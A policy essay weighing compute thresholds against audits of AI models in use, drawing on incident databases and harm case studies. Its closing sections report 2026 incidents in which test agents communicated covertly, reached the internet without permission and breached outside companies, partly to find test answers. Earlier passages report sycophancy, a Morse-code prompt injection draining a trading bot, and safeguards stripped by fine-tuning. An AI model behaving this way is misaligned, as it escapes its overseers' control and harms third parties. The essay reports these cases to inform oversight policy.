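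Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. To set a threshold where danger begins, legislators have to know which skills will emerge at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of forecasting that. A single threshold also can't suit every kind of model, because models for code or biology usually need less compute than general language models. The American executive order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it sixfold when Hooker wrote, and a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences under half of the training data.

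Hooker also argues that extra scale is an inefficient way to learn, because small models already handle common patterns well and large ones improve most on rare examples. This may help the case for thresholds, since expert knowledge of pathogens or obscure software is presumably rare in training data and could be among the things that only a large model learns.

Heim and Koessler accept that a given compute threshold will become less meaningful over time, but they suggest that the change will be gradual enough for regulators to adjust. Reasoning models cast some doubt on that view, because a tenfold saving in pre-training compute within about a year is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds.

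Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute thresholds but change what counts towards them. They sort the gaps in the law into four groups: heavy fine-tuning, reuse of an existing model (which includes distillation), model expansion and extra inference. Model expansion means enlarging a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch, and they estimate that it saves 20% to 76% of the compute. At the top of that range, the counted compute is about a quarter of what training from scratch would take. They want regulators to add such savings back when calculating a model's total compute. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed for this purpose, so a developer near the threshold would have good grounds to dispute the adjustment.

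### First arrivals and later copies

Defenders of thresholds can concede most of this and still argue that thresholds catch the models regulators most need to see, which are the first ones with a new capability. Models trained with less compute mostly reproduce what models trained with more compute did first. If new capabilities tend to appear in models with very large training compute, a threshold will cover those models even though it misses later ones that match them with less compute.

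Compute predicts capability fairly well when training methods stay roughly constant. The frontier results of Mertens and colleagues support this, as does a smaller exercise by tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Meta released eight Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, so its methods had little time to change. A trend fitted to those models predicts GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 about correctly or slightly underestimates it.

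The newest capabilities haven't always come from the largest models, though. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, scored 142.8 on the Epoch AI index in December 2024, and GPT-4.5 scored five points lower two months later. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That figure is between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26. The defence of compute thresholds therefore works for that period if the threshold is 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed several better models. This check is hard to extend into 2026 because Epoch's dataset has no compute figures for leading closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

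The value of spotting a capability first in a high-compute model depends on how soon models trained with less compute match it. Open-weight models give a rough measure of that delay, since Epoch AI estimates that several of the strongest recent ones, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching.

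Other estimates of the lag fall on both sides of four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers of open models may also tune them more heavily to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Closed companies also sometimes hold back their best models, which hides part of their lead. But open models are good enough to matter commercially. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue.

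A regulator who tests the first model to reach a capability therefore has perhaps four to eight months before a similar model is available to download, possibly from a developer below the threshold. That is long enough to evaluate the model and warn the people it puts at risk, such as companies that need to fix their software, but probably too short to pass a new law. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released as an open-weight model in April 2026, took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 3% less than the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover some of the models that catch up, along with many weaker ones, but efficiency gains would soon allow developers to train equivalent models below the new threshold.

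## How well capability predicts harm

A model's capabilities limit the damage it can do. Within that limit, the damage depends on who uses the model and for what, how many people it reaches and which safeguards are active. Developers sometimes fail to distinguish capability from risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that in 2023 OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although they were defined by what a model could do and didn't include the probability or severity of any harm.

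### From a capability to a harm

One way to break down the harm from a deployed model is to multiply four quantities:

harm = uses × share of uses that are risky × share of those that go wrong × damage each time

Capability affects all four, sometimes in opposite directions. A more capable model attracts more users, including criminals, but it may also handle risky requests more sensibly.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, worked through most of this calculation for chatbots and suicide. They wanted to know in how many conversations with American users a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. By their estimate, weekly US users of chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with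 explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that share to every chatbot. For the share that went wrong they used OpenAI's published test results, which they read as about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of GPT-5, and 8% after an update in October. The yearly totals come out as:

- 2024: 4 million risky conversations × 60% = 2.4 million failures
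- 2025: 12 million risky conversations × 33% ≈ 4 million failures

The failure rate fell by nearly half, but the number of failures rose by two-thirds because there were three times as many of these conversations. A regulator who looked only at the newer model's capability would have learned little about either change.

The study's absolute numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI measured its failure rates on deliberately challenging conversations and the study applies them to all conversations about suicide, including those on other companies' chatbots. The trend is more reliable, since the same errors affect both years, but Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell.

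The user's intentions matter at least as much as the model's behaviour. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded what went wrong in 499 publicly reported incidents. In 301 of them the problem lay in how someone used the system, and in 198 of those the person meant to do harm. Failures in development, such as a model inventing facts, contributed to 118 incidents. Most of the people harmed, such as the subjects of fake images or the targets of fraud, had never used the system.

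Safeguards can change overnight while the model itself stays much the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that xAI relaxed the filters on its chatbot Grok in July 2025, and that Grok then produced antisemitic abuse and praise for Hitler. Another update in late December let users sexualise photographs of real women and children. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. xAI later restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

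Harm also depends on the system's access to money or accounts. In May 2026 someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. Decoding Morse takes no special capability, and the same prompt would have caused no financial loss if sent to a chatbot without a wallet.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would have existed without it. If scammers would have built 20 fake shops by hand and AI lets them build 200, the marginal risk is the extra 180. After the American retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, scammers put up many imitation websites. People faked shops long before language models, but Stanford HAI reports that criminals can now clone a real site in minutes and translate it into several languages without writing code. An estimate of AI's contribution should therefore exclude the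 fake shops that scammers would have built anyway and include those that the added speed made possible. Mengesha and colleagues would also subtract any harm that AI prevents by displacing something worse.

A model's marginal risk can also be measured against other models. The first model that can carry out an attack adds all of the risk from that attack, whereas the tenth adds very little if attackers can already download the other nine. This strengthens the case for using compute thresholds to catch the first models with a new capability. But open-weight models are only months behind, so much of a closed model's marginal risk may disappear within a year of its release.

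Regulators who assess marginal risk one model at a time may also end up excusing every developer. Each of ten developers can truthfully say that withholding its model would change almost nothing, even if the ten models together have made an attack much more common. A regulator therefore has to assess the combined effect of the models as well as the effect of the latest one.

### Harms that need little compute

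**Sexual images.** When Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a fake nude, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. These image models are small by legal standards. The image generator in the European Commission's example took 1% of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) estimates two other open vision models at 5.6 × 10^22 and 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Misusing these tools doesn't take much skill either. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, added two cases from that April in which school students in Texas and Tasmania had reportedly made sexual images of classmates.

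No plausible compute threshold would cover only these models. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would also cover a vast number of harmless ones, and people could still run the tools already in circulation on their own computers. Large companies' products can do the same damage, as in the Grok episode, although xAI could restrict its tool centrally.

**Biological design.** Executive Order 14110 set a separate 10^23 threshold for biological models, a thousandth of its general threshold, so its drafters evidently thought such models could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. But a biological model only produces a design. To harm anyone with it, a person has to obtain materials, make the molecule or organism, check that it works and release it, and each step can fail. The AI Incident Database sorts its 148 additions from May to July 2026 into ten themes, none of which concerns a biological attack. This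 is only weak reassurance, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. But it does mean that the 10^23 threshold was based on a forecast, while the case against nudification tools is based on harm they have already done to people.

**Decisions about people.** Hiring and benefits systems usually perform one narrow task, such as ranking applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that such systems raise similar worries about fairness and accountability wherever people use them, so regulators can write common rules for them. General-purpose models have no common purpose, so a rule aimed at the model can target little except technical properties such as compute and size, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for many of the harms.

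Their argument is strong for harms that come from a particular use. In a January 2026 case in the AI Incident Database, Eightfold AI allegedly scored job applicants for employers in secret. If the allegation is true, the secrecy would be just as objectionable with a simple formula as with a frontier model. Florida police reportedly arrested a man in August 2024 after a false facial-recognition match, and their reliance on the match harmed him. If a company built a hiring tool on a frontier model, a training-compute threshold would cover the model but would not measure whether the hiring decisions were fair. The argument is weaker for an ability such as hacking, which a model has in every use.

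Frazier and Reddie add that a model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. For example, a medical model trained mostly on English-language literature from North American hospitals may become unreliable when a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa applies it to local records. Its training compute is the same in both places. Narrow systems can also affect many people. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

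**Invented facts.** Of the same 148 additions to the AI Incident Database, 19 concern errors in court filings, journalism and official documents, many of them citations that a chatbot had made up. More capable models may not make fewer of these errors. AA-Omniscience, a test whose results Stanford HAI reproduces, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had a hallucination rate of 26%. The much larger Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 61%, although it was among the best models on the test overall. Answering more questions correctly and declining to answer the others seem to be partly separate skills, and a lawyer who doesn't check citations depends on the model declining when it has no correct answer.

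On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the change partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in routine tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

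OpenAI had adjusted an existing model without another large training run, so the model's compute total would have barely changed. A capability test would probably have missed the problem too, because the update changed how the model tended to treat people but left its abilities much the same. The rollback may not have removed the whole problem. The AI Incident Database lists an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a Californian man's delusions before a suicide attempt on 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update.

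### Harms that need frontier capability

Cyberattacks that a model carries out largely by itself are the clearest case in which harm depends on the newest capabilities. Booth reports that in November 2025 Anthropic revealed it had intercepted a large-scale attack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic said AI's usefulness to both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point". The agents that broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026 also ran on leading companies' models.

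Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, told Booth that he expected many more cyberattacks with significant financial losses very soon. It is hard to check whether the ability to carry out such attacks increases with training compute, because developers haven't published compute figures for most of the newest closed models.

Much computer crime doesn't require a frontier model. Scams and impersonation are the largest theme in the AI Incident Database's additions from May to July 2026, with 27 entries, many involving a cloned voice or a fake video of a celebrity. In another entry from May, attackers reportedly took over high-profile Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot. Training compute may therefore predict only some of the harms grouped under "cyber risk".

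### What the incident databases hold

The AI Incident Database is the older of the two main sources. Volunteers and staff collect news reports of harms and near-harms, and human editors merge reports about the same event. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that the database held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, in March 2026. According to Stanford HAI, the annual count stayed below 100 until 2022, then rose to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

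The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, meaning potential dangers. The OECD lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards, and Stanford HAI found a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. However, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news in the OECD's data. The rising total could reflect AI becoming more dangerous, journalists writing more about AI, or both.

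The databases are good evidence that a kind of harm exists and of how it comes about, but much worse evidence of how common it is. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), an editor at the AI Incident Database, explains that the additions from May to July include a large cluster from Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of frequency. Incidents can also be added years after they happen, as the same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021.

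Mengesha and colleagues used both databases to study their question about chatbots and self-harm. Measured harm grew from 2024 to 2025 by a factor of four or of more than 50,000, depending on the counting method. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from two to 12. The number of people or conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries each summarised many cases. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and summaries, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, which they counted as one harm and four harms respectively.

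### Why the data give no rate

No published study appears to have related recorded incidents to the size or training compute of the models involved. The nearest evidence comes from tests of model behaviour. Hooker cites research in which larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more rare details from their training data, which makes leaks of private information more likely. These relationships already hold far below 10^25 FLOP, so they suggest that scale can increase some risks, but they do not support the thresholds now in law.

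A study of incidents would run into a basic problem:

reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

The databases record only the total number of incidents, not the rate of harm per conversation. If a large model and a small one each cause harm once in every million conversations, but the large one has a hundred times as many users, it will cause a hundred times as many incidents. Journalists may also be quicker to cover a famous product. A chart of incidents against compute would therefore slope upwards even if compute had no effect on safety. Major developers do appear most often in incident reports, which Booth attributes to their market dominance.

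Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. These cases are unlikely to be random. When a fake video turns up on Facebook, news coverage names Facebook but not the software that made the video. Some of that software probably runs on small open models, so leaving out the unknown cases would make large models look relatively worse. Even when an entry names a product, it may not identify the model. Many entries mention only "ChatGPT", which has run on models with very different training compute.

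Usage data is the hardest to get because developers hold it and rarely publish it by model. Nobody can count the uses of an open-weight model on private computers. Attackers don't report failed attempts, and Mengesha and colleagues lacked the data to classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Mandatory reports to regulators may eventually help, but current laws cover few developers and don't require publication.

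Without rates of harm, any ranking of harms by how closely they are linked to compute is a judgement based on individual cases. "Ordinary use" in the table means use by real customers, employees or members of the public.

| Harm | Does training compute predict it? | Does it show in ordinary use before it becomes severe? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | No. Small open models are enough | Yes, but often only once a victim finds the images |
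| Scams and impersonation | Weakly. Cheap voice and video tools are enough | Yes, as many small losses, though the tool often stays unknown |
| Unfair hiring, benefits or policing decisions | No. The use and the data matter more | Yes, but mostly in aggregate. One rejected applicant can't see the pattern |
| Invented citations and facts | Poorly. Larger models can guess more often | Yes, when someone checks |
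| Encouragement of delusions or self-harm | Poorly. Tuning and the number of users matter more | Usually, in chat logs that the developer holds |
| Accidents with robotaxis and other robots | No. Sensors, software and setting matter more | Often, as near misses and minor collisions |
| Largely autonomous cyberattacks | Probably, for the first models able to do them | Partly. Small attacks may give warning, but attackers hide them |
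| Biological attack with help from a general-purpose model | Probably, for the first models able to give real help | Perhaps not. The first visible case could be the catastrophe |
| Biological attack with help from a specialised design model | Poorly. These models need far less compute | Perhaps not, for the same reason |

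## The argument for auditing models in use, and the objection that it comes too late

Critics of compute thresholds rarely set out their case step by step, but most versions of it share a structure:

1. Regulation should follow risk.
2. The risk from an AI model depends on how people use it as well as on the model.
3. Training compute measures neither the use nor the safeguards around it.
4. Auditors can examine how people use a model and what happens as a result.
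5. Regulators should therefore audit models in use.

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. Koessler and colleagues, for example, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Many incident reports involve people misusing ordinary tools, which also supports the claim that use matters.

However, the argument doesn't give regulators a way to choose which of the many models in use to audit, and it depends on audits coming soon enough to matter. Until critics fill those gaps, they have made a case for audits but not for dropping compute thresholds. Their premises also support a broader conclusion, because if risk depends on both the model and its use, regulators have reason to examine both.

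### What critics would do instead

To measure risk better, Hooker would compare each model with others of its kind released in the same year and give extra scrutiny to those above a certain percentile. The ranking would come from an index of several measures chosen for the risks that worry the government, such as specialised biology tests if the worry is biological weapons. Using a percentile would also give regulators a predictable number of cases each year, which would help new safety institutes build expertise. Developers could run most of these tests before release, so her proposal is closer to an improved threshold than to an audit of models in use.

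Frazier and Reddie argue by comparing two vehicles. Experienced drivers taking Ford F-150 pickup trucks down a narrow street at 10 mph are much less dangerous than inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 mph, even though the trucks would seem more dangerous judged by weight and power alone. Both groups have to obey the same speed limits, and Frazier and Reddie want AI rules to depend on the setting in the same way.

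The comparison shows that use matters, but road law also regulates the vehicle. Manufacturers must meet safety standards before they sell a car, and most countries require a separate licence for heavy lorries, however carefully people drive them. Speed limits also work partly because the police can see a speeding car, whereas much AI use is private.

Frazier and Reddie's proposal focuses on training data. Developers would disclose which subjects the data covers, where it came from and how old it is, along with results on standard measures of bias. An industry body or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would then rate the model for particular uses, much as video games are rated for age groups. Ratings could expire as the data aged, and auditors would check the ratings against real use. Such a rating could be very useful to a hospital choosing a diagnostic model, but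 less useful to a regulator worried about hacking, because a model can learn to write exploits from the same code that teaches it to program well.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) distinguishes releasing a model from deploying a system. A developer releases a model by giving other people its weights and code, while someone deploys a system by running a model so that its outputs affect something. Howard argues that weights are just a list of numbers and do nothing until someone runs them, so he would regulate deployment but not release.

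He defines deployment broadly. It includes use inside the company, which he sees no safety reason to treat differently, and training, if the developer has connected the unfinished model to outside systems. He also keeps a compute threshold. Under his changes to SB 1047, the law would cover a deployed system if the combined training compute of its models exceeded the threshold. An earlier statement of his, which Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, comes closer to regulating only applications. In that statement, he wanted rules for high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but none for developing models.

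These proposals would cover different things, as three cases show.

| Would the proposal reach it? | Hooker's index | Frazier and Reddie's ratings | Howard's rule for deployed systems | Rules for high-risk applications only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small diagnostic model in a hospital | Only if it stands out among similar models | Yes | No, its compute is too low | Yes |
| A frontier model that only its developer's staff use | Unclear, since the index ranks released models | Unclear, since the ratings advise outside users | Yes | Probably not |
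| A large open-weight model on the day of release | Yes, if it ranks high enough | Yes, if the developer discloses its data | Not until someone runs it | Not until someone uses it in a listed area |

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University shifts attention further from the model. It argues that harm comes from the way people, institutions and technology interact, so making one component safer may not make anyone safer. For example, after the levees around New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay criticises AI safety work that begins with a dangerous capability and then imagines how it might cause harm. It recommends starting from the harm and looking for every place where someone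 could prevent it. It also recommends that organisations that deploy AI assess their own uses, with help from outside experts, but not be responsible for systemic risks.

This makes sense for sexual images made without consent, the essay's main case study, because people have already been harmed and investigators can trace how an image was made, shared and left online. The method is harder to apply when nobody has suffered the harm yet.

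### Replies from the defenders

The most common reply is that a compute threshold is only a filter, which selects models for closer scrutiny without deciding whether they are dangerous. Heim and Koessler consider it misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because a regulator can use both. The filter argument answers the objection that compute measures risk badly, since a filter can be useful without measuring risk well, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

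Another reply is that startups would suffer most if regulators examined every model. This objection is strong against universal capability tests but weaker against rules for particular applications. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can reasonably expect to check it, whatever the tool's size, and the developer of an unrelated chatbot would pay nothing.

A fixed threshold also wouldn't limit the cost of testing to a few rich companies for long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

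The reply that matters most for timing is that regulators must anticipate some harms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones. An audit of harm can't find these in advance. A regulator who waits for harm accepts, at a minimum, this much of it:

harm before action = cases needed to notice the problem × damage per case

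Suppose it takes ten reports to reveal a new kind of scam that costs each victim $2,000. The delay costs $20,000, a tolerable price for good evidence. But if the harm is an engineered pandemic, the first case may be the catastrophe, and no audit afterwards, however careful, will make up for the delay.

As an alternative, Transformer suggested in October 2024 that testing proceed in steps, starting with a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities. If the whole generation proved harmless, regulators could raise the threshold and repeat the process with the next one. This is sensible as long as each generation uses much more compute than the last. GPT-5 broke that pattern, and it would probably have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and gone untested.

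Hooker accepts that governments may act before harm occurs, but she wants evidence that a given threshold would reduce the risks they are targeting. She compares this with precautionary rules on climate and public health, which governments justify by weighing the science. Her demand seems fair, but evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened has to come from tests of capability, forecasts and smaller incidents. A regulator who insisted on observing harm of that kind first would rule out the only evidence available.

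The objection therefore holds against audits that wait for harm. It is much weaker against audits that test what a model can do, because an auditor can run those tests before anyone outside the company uses the model. But a law about "models in use" may not give the auditor access that early.

### When a release can't be undone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. It loses that option if it publishes the model's weights, because it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes.

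Safeguards don't always last either. MacCarthy reports that users can sometimes remove an open model's guardrails in minutes. Howard shows how little training it can take to change a model's behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B gave the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and denied the existence of detention camps in Xinjiang. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, and the new version contradicted the old one on both subjects. Many people would welcome that change, but the same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

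An auditor who starts after a model's open release has no single operator to question and no central record of conversations. The audit can still warn software companies to fix a weakness that the model can exploit. But it can't lead to a recall, so the examination that could prevent harm has to happen before the model is released for public use.

Howard opposes making safety a condition of release because anyone can modify an open model for any purpose, so its developer could never show that it would stay safe. He concludes that the requirement would in effect ban open frontier models and leave the field to large companies. He is right that no developer can promise how strangers will use a model, but a test can require less than that. Testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure whether the model then gives substantial help with, say, a biological weapon. Most models might pass.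 The hard decision is what to do about a model that fails. Howard's objection still applies to that model, because users could remove any safeguard built into its weights.

He also points out that open release benefits safety. Researchers need a model's weights and internal activity to study it properly, and companies that only sell access usually keep these secret. Outsiders can therefore examine open models more easily than closed ones, even though nobody can correct every copy after release.

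The Trump administration's voluntary review of AI models apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy wants to include them and uses Meta as his example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during security testing and altered an outside company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange to test the closed model rigorously and exempt its open successor, which would be harder to correct.

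MacCarthy argues that banning a dangerous open model would still have some effect, because most people download models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach the companies that provide these services. He concedes that it can't easily reach facilities abroad and hopes for cooperation with China. Such a ban could reduce harms that depend on many careless or unskilled users. It would do much less to stop a small, determined group that had downloaded the weights on the day of release, and one such group may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

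MacCarthy also says that people can strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer still runs the result and can shut it down, but it can't shut down a distilled copy that someone runs elsewhere.

### Use inside the company

A model can also do harm before its developer releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects the most advanced systems to be deployed first inside the companies that build them, and it found almost no governance of that stage. It also found that most of the legal definitions it examined were broad enough for "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release.

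*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use of a model can be riskier than public use. Developers often give their own staff versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also have permission to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot would normally have none of these permissions, even if it ran on the same weights.

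Outsiders also get much less warning when a company uses a model internally. When a company sells a model, customers complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Internal use produces none of this, so regulators know only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drugs, where companies submit trial plans before they start testing.

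The laws cover internal use unevenly. The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this would usually cover an internal model once staff have connected it to other tools, though they note that nobody has tested this reading. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, but the code requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

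California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must review their assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively" or gives regulators an independent way to check the summaries, which don't have to include the underlying test results.

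A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government demand code, data and weights from developers of advanced models and ban them from deploying a model that didn't comply. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model for its own research for years without triggering the ban. The government would also have to know about the model before it could demand its code, data or weights.

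Even a well-written rule has to deal with models that keep changing. Each new version of a public model gives auditors an obvious time to test it, but staff can fine-tune an internal model every day and keep connecting it to new tools. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then alters in small steps throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, although the company judged each step too minor to report.

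### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) attributed the breach to both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later identified the prototype as the main cause and described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were running with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full capabilities.

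Signs had been appearing for two months. On 12 May, during a training run, an AI agent left a message for other agents, although OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's staff opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were communicating and online again.

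From 11 to 13 July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data, mainly in search of answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the agents to the breach the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several chances to act. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their independent analysis didn't cover the weeks when the first signs appeared.

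OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's models broke into three real organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

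The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had probably reached a real company and carried on. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, talked itself out of it and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken in.

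Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring used with the public versions. Anthropic claims those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. An audit that relied on victims' complaints would therefore have found the Hugging Face breach but missed at least two of Anthropic's. Meta didn't disclose the breach from its testing until 5 August, almost four weeks after Muse Spark 1.1 became available to customers on 9 July.

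### What would have caught them

A compute threshold would have identified OpenAI and Anthropic as developers to watch, which regulators already knew. Any protection would have had to come from the duties attached to the threshold, such as the EU's requirements to secure a model and report serious incidents. A reporting duty helps only after the company notices an incident, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest case.

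An audit limited to publicly released products would have missed the events too. OpenAI's prototype was never a product, and the models with public versions were running without the public safeguards. The auditor might still have learned something useful about capabilities. OpenAI's July statement cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complex hacking operations. A regulator could have inferred from results like these that a stronger unreleased model needed better containment, but could not have learned from them what was happening inside OpenAI.

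An audit that covered internal use could have done better, if the law defined that use to include training and testing. Howard's definition comes close, but it covers training only when the developer connects the model to outside systems. OpenAI thought it had prevented any such connection, but its agents made one themselves. A rule triggered by that connection would have applied only after containment had failed. It would be safer to cover any training run or test that gives a capable model the means to act, even if the developer believes the model is isolated.

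The timing of an audit would still have mattered, because sixty days passed between the first message on 12 May and the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. If an inspector visited on one day in each 91-day quarter, on a schedule unrelated to events at OpenAI, the chance of a visit in that period would have been 60/91, or about 66%. With one visit a year, it would have been about 16%. The inspector would also have had to look at the right records and understand them, which OpenAI's own leaders failed to do in early July.

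Anthropic's experience suggests that the search can be quick. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The evidence from April was already in its records, but nobody had looked for it. An independent auditor with access to those records and a reason to search them might have found it months earlier.

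Testing also carries risk. These breaches happened because companies were measuring dangerous capabilities with safeguards turned down, and many proposals for pre-release audits would require more tests of this kind. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. A law requiring such tests would have to set standards for containing them, including when an outside company runs the environment, as Irregular did for both Anthropic and Meta.

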